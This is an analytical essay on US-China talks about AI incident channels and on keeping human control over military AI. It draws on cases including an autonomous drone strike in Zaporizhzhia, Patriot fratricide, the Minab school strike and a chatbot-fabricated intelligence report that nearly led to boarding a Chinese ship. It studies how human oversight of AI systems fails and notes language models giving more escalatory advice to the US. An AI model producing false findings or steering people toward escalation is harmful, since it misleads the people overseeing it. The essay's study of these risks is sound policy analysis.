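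In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Diplomats and science officials had shaped the 2024 talks, but trade negotiators now coordinate the subject, according to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai. The trade teams meet often, which gives the dialogue a stable forum, but Fudan's commentators expected it to lean towards export controls and similar issues.

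The first session under the new arrangement took place in September, during the eighth round of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Later that month Xi made a state visit to Washington, and both governments announced they would set up a channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which refers to "super intelligence" incidents because Trump prefers that term to AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "AI-related incidents", and neither text defines an incident.

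China's foreign ministry also said that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications and crisis prevention, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The same weekend, Trump told reporters that the United States was well ahead in AI and that he was "not looking to open it up". That reluctance need not block an incident channel, since a warning can be short and reveal little about how a system works, though an explanation that the other side could check would reveal more.

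The military side moved faster in November. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Later that month, officers met in Shanghai to review the two countries' rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the AI channel was still being built, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said it would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents.

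Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. He describes it in two ways in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. The burst of fire in the invented case would violate the first version but probably not the second.

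VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting contains the understanding. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention its military use. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. For now, it is too vague to help a rival judge a particular shot.

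### Did the November dialogue take place?

The two governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue by the end of November. Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as upcoming. It is unclear whether the meeting happened, and neither government appears to have published results by 5 December.

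The agenda matters because the September agreement left almost everything open. A Chinese official involved in the negotiations said time had been short and the two sides planned to work on specifics in November, according to the state-media account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The account suggested that the two sides agree on what counts as a serious risk, which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. It also called for consequences for a government that fails to report. Without at least a reporting threshold and a deadline, a government that stays silent after an incident breaks no rule, so its rival can learn nothing from the silence.

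### Which line would an officer use?

The experts VOA interviewed about the AI channel were mostly thinking of civilian accidents. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thought the most likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold and assign technical staff.

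If a naval drone opens fire, officials could treat it as an AI incident or a military one. Economic officials lead the AI talks and defence officials lead the military talks, so each group could assume that the other will handle it. The military line is the better choice when a system fires or crosses a border, because the officers on it can hold back ships and aircraft. Technical staff can join once the shooting has stopped. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both countries' leaders, which would require a route past the duty officers.

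Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. An incident line requires little of either government, which may be why they could agree on it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need "a habit of talking". The unanswered calls of 2001 and 2023 support this argument, since officials are unlikely to trust a line in a crisis if they have never used it in calm conditions.

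### Blaming the machine

A government could order an attack and then blame the software. Autonomous weapons make this excuse more plausible, because real faults occur and outsiders can't inspect the code. A rival could also mistake a real accident for a deliberate attack. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The US government said the crew had taken it for a fighter, but Iran's government never accepted that it was a mistake.

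One answer is to make a state pay compensation and withdraw the weapons whether or not it ordered the shot, so that it gains much less by blaming the machine. A state that claims a malfunction also admits that it has deployed an unreliable weapon. If it then leaves identical vessels at sea, its rival has good reason to doubt the claim, and a second "malfunction" in the same disputed waters will be harder to believe than the first.

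A government that does not want a war may publicly accept an attacker's excuse that it privately disbelieves, because this lets it hold back without appearing weak. But the attacker may then learn that small attacks have few consequences. A channel for explaining incidents could therefore make a large war less likely while making harassment at sea more common, and no agreement on incidents has fully resolved that trade-off.

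Genuine accidents may also go unreported, as they did in Payne's games, and India was slow to explain its missile in 2022. States have reason to stay silent when they are embarrassed, want to protect secrets or are unsure of the cause. Agreeing in advance that they must call weakens these motives, because the officer on duty no longer has to decide whether calling is wise.

### Events faster than a phone call

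A hotline can affect the decisions that follow a first exchange of fire, such as whether to send warships or put missiles on alert. Those decisions usually take minutes or hours because people make them. A hotline cannot stop two machines that exchange fire within seconds. In the invented case, the first exchange was over before anyone could have picked up a phone.

This advantage disappears if the later steps are automated too. If B's reinforcements had been uncrewed vessels already nearby, with standing instructions to return fire, both sides could have lost their whole patrol by 06:05. Liao told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so it can decide and act faster than its adversaries, which would leave less time for a call to help.

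States therefore need to have precautions against machine-speed exchanges in place before one starts. Rivals could agree on a minimum distance between their armed uncrewed vessels, or on a rule that a vessel which loses its link holds fire and heads home. They could also have the vessel broadcast a signal while doing so, though an attacker could fake it. The minimum distance is the easiest of these for a rival to check, because any radar can show it, but it is also the hardest to agree on in disputed waters, where each side sends patrols to show that it will not keep away.

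## What does it take to keep human intervention possible?

Some guardrails work without a human operator, such as a minimum distance between armed vessels or a rule that a vessel without a communications link holds fire. Under most proposals for military AI, a person should also be able to question, change, stop or refuse what a system does. That person needs time, information from outside the system, some understanding of how it fails, the authority to say no, and a control that still works. Diplomats have argued mostly about what to call this arrangement, but procedures and equipment determine whether a particular headquarters has it.

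### Approving, supervising or setting the task

Specialists describe the person overseeing a system as in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. A person in the loop must approve each strike the system proposes before it acts. A person on the loop watches the system act on its own and can stop it. Guns that defend warships against incoming missiles can work this way. A person out of the loop chooses an area, a period and a kind of target, and then takes no further part.

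Approving and supervising differ most when the person does nothing because they are asleep, unsure or cut off by jamming. A system that needs approval then holds fire, while a supervised system goes ahead. Holding fire may result in the loss of a warship if a missile is coming, but in a border incident it is usually the safer mistake.

Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes "last-mile autonomy", which both armies in Ukraine use routinely. An operator picks the target, and software steers the drone for the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the link. The operator may then be unable to call off the attack.

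According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons said the experts' definition covers a weapon that selects which objects to hit within a category set by the people planning the attack. The definition does not apply if the planners pick out a particular enemy formation, because they have then determined the targets themselves.

### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

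On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone of this second type killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Hindustan Times, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that operators sent about six drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. The drones had cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator. One drone's software selected a target, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. It failed to hit them and instead flew into the side of a block of flats, where the blast reached people who had taken cover.

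War on the Rocks (2026) calls the drone a weapon with "no human involvement". This is overstated because people chose the area and the kind of target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, more narrowly called the incident the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) draws on the same investigation, so it is not independent confirmation. The evidence comes from Ukrainian commanders and specialists who examined the wreckage. It is unusually detailed because the drone's computer was unencrypted and the specialists could read the targeting code.

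Nobody could have recalled the drone after launch, even if the operators had learned that people were sheltering nearby. The strike came during a full-scale war and did not widen it. A similar drone that strayed over a quiet border could start the kind of crisis that hotlines are meant to contain.

### Why "human in the loop" settles little

A person can make the final decision even when software has shaped everything they see. Suppose 400 reports reach a headquarters overnight. A decision-support system selects nine, drafts three possible responses and puts one at the top. The officer on duty reads the nine reports and approves the first response. A human was in the loop, but the officer never saw the other 391 reports and had no reason to think of a fourth response.

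Human review can also be superficial. War on the Rocks cites reports that officers in Gaza spent just 20 seconds reviewing a target that an algorithm had identified. It also discusses an American strike on a school in Iran that allegedly relied on outdated data. An algorithm reportedly identified that target too, and the reviewers did not catch the error. A longer review might not have helped if they were looking at the same outdated data.

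Nuclear planning has a similar weakness. In a speech published by the Arms Control Association as *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that faster operations may endanger human oversight of key decisions and of the plans behind them. He quotes the commander of American nuclear forces, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. If software helps to write a strike plan in peacetime, it influences the options a president sees years later, even if no AI is running when the president decides.

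### Five conditions, and how they fail in a crisis

Human intervention takes time, and this is the condition that most obviously fails. At the Geneva talks in September 2026, Singapore's delegate said that an air-defence system may face threats that arrive within seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene meaningfully (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, session transcript). A year earlier, Human Rights Watch had said that how much control a kill switch gives depends on how long the operator has to use it, as Varella (2025) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. For the fastest weapons, the real human decision is when to switch them on, and in a crisis commanders will want to leave them on.

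Independent information comes from a source that does not pass through the system being checked. On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had entered the live system. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and the alarm ended within minutes. Software that merges every sensor into a single picture may leave staff without a way to check the sensors directly, or without practice in doing so. An enemy may also jam or destroy the independent source early in a conflict.

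Operators need to know when a system tends to be wrong, though they do not need to read its code. They learn this mostly in exercises and routine operations, but a crisis brings unusual movements, missing data and tired replacement crews. The system may then fail in ways that nobody on duty has seen.

Officers may have the authority to refuse a system's recommendation but find it hard to use. If they must justify every rejection in writing but can approve with a click, the procedure favours approval. Fear of blame adds to this, because an officer who rejects a correct warning may lose a ship, while one who approves a false warning can say that the system recommended it. A headquarters could ask for the same short explanation for approvals and rejections, but approvals would then be slower.

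Finally, the person needs a way to stop or recall the system. Armies have a reason to fly drones without the radio link this requires, because an enemy can jam the link or use it to find the operator. Some nuclear weapons have the same limit, since the United States can recall bombers in flight but not ballistic missiles.

To intervene, a person needs all five conditions at the same time. If each held in nine crises out of ten, independently of the others, all five would hold in about six out of ten.

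### Disputed words: "control" and "judgment"

From 2013, the British organisation Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" to exclude token approval by someone who knows too little to object. In Geneva, states instead worked with "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Varella lists Australia, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom among the phrase's supporters in May 2025, although Austria and Belgium would have preferred the word "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase.

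"Meaningful" human control implies that some forms of control are too weak to count. "Context-appropriate" human control allows the amount to vary. Ireland gave the example of a weapon on the open sea, which might need less direct control than one in a city. Human Rights Watch objected that the level of control available should determine where a weapon may operate, not the reverse. The open sea has few civilians, but rival warships meet there, so it is a poor example of a place that needs less control when the concern is escalation.

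American diplomats argued that states read these terms differently and that combining them into one standard would leave even more room for interpretation. They preferred to spell out existing legal rules and the measures that implement them. South Korea, which accepted the need for new rules, also worried about confusion and asked for a written explanation if the phrase stayed.

States' explanations differed. South Africa used "judgment" for the decision to employ a weapon and "control" for involvement in its operation. Australia also counted testing and preset limits as control. Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said the law does not always require direct control while a weapon selects and attacks a target. Human Rights Watch replied that people should exercise control at the time of the attack, because they must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage in conditions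 that change quickly. Even the operators of the Zaporizhzhia drone had indirect control on the loosest reading of the term, since they chose the area and its developers chose the category of target.

The wording changed again in 2026. In March the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. The proposal resembled the Pentagon's existing directive on autonomous weapons, which requires an appropriate level of human judgment. In September the chair offered "control and human judgment", which attaches "human" only to the second noun. Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase could suggest continuous human control over a weapon. The United Kingdom argued that human control is only one part of the controls a weapon needs. Greece preferred the older wording but accepted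 the new one because the rest of the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to attach "human" to both nouns.

The experts adopted the new order. Turkey stated for the record that it does not read the phrase as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. A week later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said states should choose their own forms of control, while Austria said humans must always remain in control. Both had joined the consensus on the phrase, so they still disagree about human control despite accepting the same wording.

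Late deletions from the UN text on autonomous weapons may matter more than its word order. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, relaying a Washington Post report, says American and Russian diplomats removed a requirement that a person check certain AI-identified military targets before a strike. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that the final text also lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. An operator who cannot predict what a weapon will do has little basis for deciding when to stop it. A month earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had defended these properties, calling testing and adequate predictability essential to making human control meaningful.

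In November the American delegation said that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian's reporting. The United States therefore seems willing to use the phrase "human control" in talks between leaders, although it would not accept it in a multilateral text.

The ICRC also asks that people control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, and it wants to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This limit would protect a civilian bus that soldiers had briefly used, but not a rival's early-warning radar, which matters more for escalation.

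### The nuclear promise, clause by clause

In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their sovereign decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. Almost every part of that sentence can be read strictly or loosely.

| Words | What they cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "maintain" | Existing practice continues | How much of the existing system already runs automatically |
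| "human control and involvement" | A person takes part and can change the outcome | Whether confirming a machine's result is enough |
| "all actions critical to" | Every step on which the decision depends | Which steps are critical; each government decides for itself |
| "informing" | Warning, intelligence and the leader's briefing | Whether anyone must see the original data |
| "executing" | Checking and sending the order, and launching | Anything after launch |
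| Sovereign decisions on nuclear employment | The use of nuclear weapons | Alerts, movements of launchers and conventional strikes |

"Informing" could be the most demanding word in the promise, because a strict reading would require a person to be involved wherever software selects which alarms go up the chain of command. Under a looser reading, it would be enough for a general to read the president an AI-written summary.

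The last row leaves the largest gap, because a government could keep the promise and still let software recommend steps that might start a nuclear crisis, such as putting missiles on alert or striking an entangled radar.

The American version, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, covers the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. Adding "terminate" is useful because a president who wants to end a nuclear exchange needs people and communications that still work after the first strikes.

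The promise also does not specify how many people must agree. In the United States, for example, one leader decides. Advisers may join the call, but neither the defence secretary nor the generals can veto the decision. Pairs of officers further down the chain confirm that the order is genuine but do not assess whether it is wise. They may refuse an illegal order, but they would have only minutes to judge it and little information of their own. "Human control" then depends heavily on one person and one briefing, so there are few chances to catch an error in the briefing.

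Requiring several leaders to agree, as China may do, protects well against one who is angry, drunk or panicking, because that leader has to persuade the others. It protects less well against false data, because three people who read the same faulty summary will probably make the same mistake. Collective approval also takes longer, and an attack that kills or isolates one leader might prevent a decision altogether. A state that fears such an attack has a reason to let fewer people decide, and it could go from three approvers to one without breaking a promise worded like the one made in 2022.

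### Designing systems that people can stop

The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the Geneva expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), contains the most detailed public list of design measures. It would have states ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time, or that the weapon can disable or destroy itself. Automatic shutdown, such as the lost-link rule for vessels, has an advantage over a stop button because it works without a message from an operator. But an enemy who learns of the rule can clear a whole area of these weapons by jamming their communications.

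Stopping a network is harder than stopping a single weapon. The adopted definition covers a "combination" of weapons and other components. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) notes that the parts that find, check and attack a target may change with the circumstances. If a commander shuts down one launcher, the software might pass the target to another. A stop command therefore has to cancel the attack on every component that has received the target data.

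Limits on area and time keep working when communications fail. The draft also limits the types of target and the number of attacks, and bars a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. Short authorisations are especially useful in a crisis. Suppose an officer approves a six-hour patrol by an autonomous vessel, and a border clash begins two hours later while the communications link is down. The vessel will operate for another four hours under an approval given before the clash. If each approval expires after an hour, the vessel will stand down within an hour of the clash starting.

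A limit on the number of attacks would also help. A vessel that may fire at only one target per approval can still cause an incident, but it needs further approval to continue attacking. The chair's September proposal left this limit out, and the ICRC, Egypt, Ireland and Portugal asked to restore it. The ICRC also noted that the proposed limits set no maximum area or duration, and insisted that states apply all of the measures. Canada disagreed, saying that the measures depend on context and that states are not obliged to apply them all.

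In another reservation, Turkey said it understands the rule on mission changes to allow autonomous functions that a person has authorised in advance, including for self-protection. That exception could cover some of the most dangerous cases, such as the hypothetical vessel that misclassified a patrol ship's searchlight as an attack.

Cross-checks from separate sensors reduce false alarms, but only if the sensors fail for different reasons. Suppose a satellite and a radar each give a false alarm in one of every 100 tests. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about one test in 10,000. If the same software interprets both and causes most of the errors, the rate may stay close to one in 100. Requiring both sensors to agree also means missing more real attacks. If each independently detects 95% of attacks, both will detect only about 90%. Armed forces can accept that loss more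 easily when agreement is required for an irreversible step, such as a missile launch, than when it is required for a harmless one, such as waking a commander.

Requiring a second officer's approval adds little independent judgment if both officers are looking at the same screen. It would be better to show one of them the system's summary and the other the original reports, and to have each record an opinion before they discuss it.

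### Where three saved minutes go

Faster software does not automatically give a leader more time. In a hypothetical case, a satellite reports incoming missiles and the country has ten minutes to decide whether to launch its own. Staff need six minutes to assess the alarm and prepare a briefing, leaving the leader four. A ground radar that can show whether the missiles are real reports at minute eight. The country then buys an AI system that cuts the staff work to three minutes.

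| Case | Briefing ready | Decision due | Time to deliberate | Radar report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Minute 6 | Minute 10 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes before the decision |
| AI, and the leader gets the saved time | Minute 3 | Minute 10 | 7 minutes | 2 minutes before the decision |
| AI, and staff prepare more options | Minute 6 | Minute 10 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes before the decision |
| AI, and commanders bring the deadline forward | Minute 3 | Minute 7 | 4 minutes | 1 minute after the decision |

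The risk falls only if the leader gets the minutes the AI saves and uses them to deliberate, for example by asking what else might explain the alarm, calling the rival government and waiting for the radar. Checking the AI's work will take some of the saved time. If the AI extends the leader's time from four minutes to seven and checking takes two, the leader has five minutes, one more than before.

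If staff use the time to prepare more options, the leader has more to read but no more time to decide. Bringing the deadline forward is worse than having no AI, because the leader still has four minutes but must decide before the radar report arrives. Commanders might sensibly do this to get their missiles out of the silos with time to spare.

A government could protect the saved time by ruling out any launch decision before the second sensor has reported. Countries whose submarines give them a secure second strike can follow this rule most easily. A country that expects to lose its whole arsenal at minute ten will find it much harder to wait, particularly if the radar report is late.

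## Do people catch the machine's errors in time?

Extra time helps only if someone uses it to question the machine's output. People have caught dangerous errors shortly before forces acted on them, but they have also trusted wrong outputs and overruled correct ones. Researchers have measured how readily people follow bad advice in a simple recognition task, but they know much less about whether bad advice makes people escalate.

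### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched five ballistic missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the Serpukhov-15 bunker, refused to report the alert as a confirmed attack. According to Arab News, he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles, not five. He also did not fully trust Oko, which was new, and ground radars showed no missiles. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the false alarm.

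Petrov told the BBC thirty years later that nobody would have questioned him if he had reported an attack. "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," he said. Arab News goes too far in concluding that he prevented a retaliatory nuclear strike. His superiors would still have had to believe his report, and Soviet leaders would have had to order a launch while their radars showed nothing. Few people would know of the case if Petrov had passed the alarm on and a general had quietly cancelled it.

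Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because it showed a small attack. The American false alarm of November 1979 showed a large one, so the same reasoning would have favoured believing it. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* reports that air-defence aircraft took off, though none carried nuclear weapons and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert level. Officers caught the error by checking the warning against the sensors. This is better evidence for human checks than Petrov's case, because the next shift would probably have made the same check, whereas Petrov thought another officer might not have made his decision.

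### The Patriot crews of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen aboard. On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces the Patriot accidents partly to faults in the automated tracking and in the system for telling friend from foe, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. If the crew had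 held fire a little longer, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crew thought the missile was coming at them, so waiting would have felt like risking their own lives. Both aircraft belonged to allies, and neither accident widened the war. If the same software had misidentified a rival's aircraft during a crisis, the crew's trust in it could have caused accidental escalation.

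### What the aircraft experiments measured

Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own forces or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds each. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had supposedly had "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

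Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People who got every practice answer wrong changed more than 25% of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

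Half of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The curve therefore shows how much people rely on AI, which is not quite the same as automation bias. The differences are also only a few percentage points, and the participants were members of the public.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, civilians switched to the AI's answer in an estimated 18.2% of cases where it was wrong, compared with 8.3% for cadets. These estimates adjust for practice scores, AI background, age and sex.

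The gap is large, but its cause is uncertain. The cadets were American and took the test in 2025, while the civilians came from nine countries and took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with 52% for civilians. The statistical adjustment should remove much of that advantage, but it cannot establish that military training caused the gap. Students identifying aircraft for a small course bonus are also under much less pressure than officers in a crisis.

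### Does AI advice make people escalate?

Neither experiment asked participants to choose between force and restraint. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), comes closer to a real crisis. It used crisis games in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. The games varied how much players knew about a rival's use of AI, so they tested reactions to the rival's technology, not what happens when an officer receives advice from AI.

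Earlier surveys cited by Kahn and colleagues suggest that some American military personnel trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how armed forces should use and supervise it. These attitudes may encourage caution, but a survey cannot show how the same officers would respond to an actual recommendation. These studies therefore leave open whether AI advice makes officers more or less inclined to escalate. Models that escalate when they play a simulated leader might still have little influence on an experienced adviser.

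The effect probably depends on what the software recommends and to whom. In *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, all eight language models gave more escalatory advice to the United States than to China. If American and Chinese staffs consulted the same model and followed it equally often, the Americans would tend to get the more aggressive plan. Rejecting bad advice more often would reduce this difference, but only if officers recognised the advice as bad.

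It is harder to learn whether an AI was right when it advises on war than when it identifies aircraft. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) compare AI advice with military codes. A navy can learn that its code has failed when the enemy reads a message and acts on it. But if a government launches a pre-emptive strike because AI has interpreted troop movements as preparations for an attack, nobody can establish afterwards whether the attack would have come. Participants in the aircraft task learned after each practice round whether they were right. Leaders rarely get such feedback, so Horowitz's expectation that experience will align trust with performance is more plausible for target recognition than for strategic advice.

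### The report about a Chinese cargo ship

On 18 September CNN reported that American forces had come close to boarding a Chinese ship that spring, during the war with Iran (summarised in full in Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*). An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot produced a false finding that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report.

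Commanders believed an intelligence report that was formatted like any other, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered that a chatbot had produced the central claim, and halted the operation.

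People caught the error in time, but only after the analyst and the commanders had missed it. The accounts omit what prompted the closer look, so it is hard to know whether a routine procedure worked or somebody happened to be suspicious. The planners also had more time than they would have had after a missile warning, because a cargo ship moves slowly and a boarding takes hours to prepare.

The evidence comes from CNN's anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not comment. One source said the report had "almost started a war". The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* describes this as a near miss with World War III, which none of the quoted sources claimed. Homeland Security Newswire described the supposed components as bound for Iran, but The Standard's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* notes that CNN did not specify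 the ship's destination. Another CNN source said this kind of AI error was not isolated in the intelligence community. If so, the number of errors that nobody caught would matter more than this one success, and there is no public count of them.

### The school in Minab

The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, shows how a mistake can pass through human review. It was a targeting error rather than a case of escalation, since it happened on the first day of a war Washington had already decided to fight. Arab News reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, said "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

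On 28 February 2026 two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school. They killed 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Other counts are higher and include adults. A UN-backed fact-finding mission put the total at more than 150 people.

Most of what the public knows about the cause of the Minab school strike comes from officials who described an internal Pentagon inquiry to reporters. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and American databases still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* adds that satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground years before the attack.

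According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, an intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019 but entered them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The people preparing the strike never received the warning. They also had less time than usual because the Trump administration had ordered an overwhelming opening assault. In addition, the Pentagon had cut staff who worked on protecting civilians.

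| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Well supported, although the US military has not officially accepted responsibility | UN-backed mission; officials familiar with the inquiry |
| US forces used AI to process data during the campaign | Established | Cooper confirmed it without naming any system |
| The targeting database was out of date | Alleged | Officials familiar with the inquiry |
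| Some staff expected the Maven Smart System to flag old or inconsistent intelligence | Alleged | The same officials. Maven's maker, Palantir, says this was not its responsibility and that there is no evidence its software was at fault |
| Software proposed the school as a target | Undisclosed | Reports say Maven generated targets in the campaign, but do not establish that it generated this one |
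| What reviewers looked at before approving the strike | Undisclosed | The Pentagon has not published the inquiry |

War on the Rocks wrote that an algorithm had reportedly identified the school as a target. The later accounts of the inquiry report only that people relied too heavily on software to spot bad data. That reliance would have been dangerous even if a human had chosen every target.

Researchers call this an error of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raises no alert. An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as happened with the Chinese ship. Kahn and colleagues could test only errors of commission, so the cadets' good results do not show whether they would have noticed a missing alert.

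After the strike, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Palantir also built tools to recheck the intelligence behind targets. Software that compared every entry with recent images might have found the playground. But staff could start treating the absence of a flag as proof that a target is valid, which is allegedly how the reliance on Maven went wrong. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that speakers at a Washington hearing in September raised the related problem of speed. A second AI check saves time only if people do not have to verify its results too.

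### Training operators and commanders

The West Point experiment is the most encouraging evidence for training, but it did not compare cadets before and after a course. All cadets study military technology and learn to work with AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this probably helped but concede they cannot prove it. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* recommends AI literacy for national security leaders, planners and analysts. The advice is sensible, but it does not show whether such teaching works.

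The content of training matters. Patriot crews were fully trained, and their training had included learning to trust the system. Horowitz and Kahn's results also raise the possibility that a short introductory course would make people rely on AI more before they understand its limits. This is only an inference, because the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

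Operators need practice with realistic failures, including alarms in which several screens repeat the same false data. Eurasia Review warns that three consistent reports may all come from one invented event and suggests introducing faults in tests. To test for the kind of mistake that nearly led to the boarding, a headquarters could plant a well-written but false report in an exercise and record whether anyone asks for the original intelligence.

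Commanders need this training as much as analysts do. Before they order a boarding or an alert, they should ask which claim the decision depends on and whether software produced it. An analyst who expects those questions has a reason to check the manifest before sending the report.

### Showing how reliable the advice is

Cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. For matched civilians, the rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. In the full sample of 9,000 people, the description had a small effect.

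The experiments show that some users will act on information about reliability, but not that the information improved their decisions. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often. A misleading confidence score on a real system could influence trained officers in the same way. The experiments also described the reliability of the adviser as a whole, whereas Maven reportedly scores each possible target separately.

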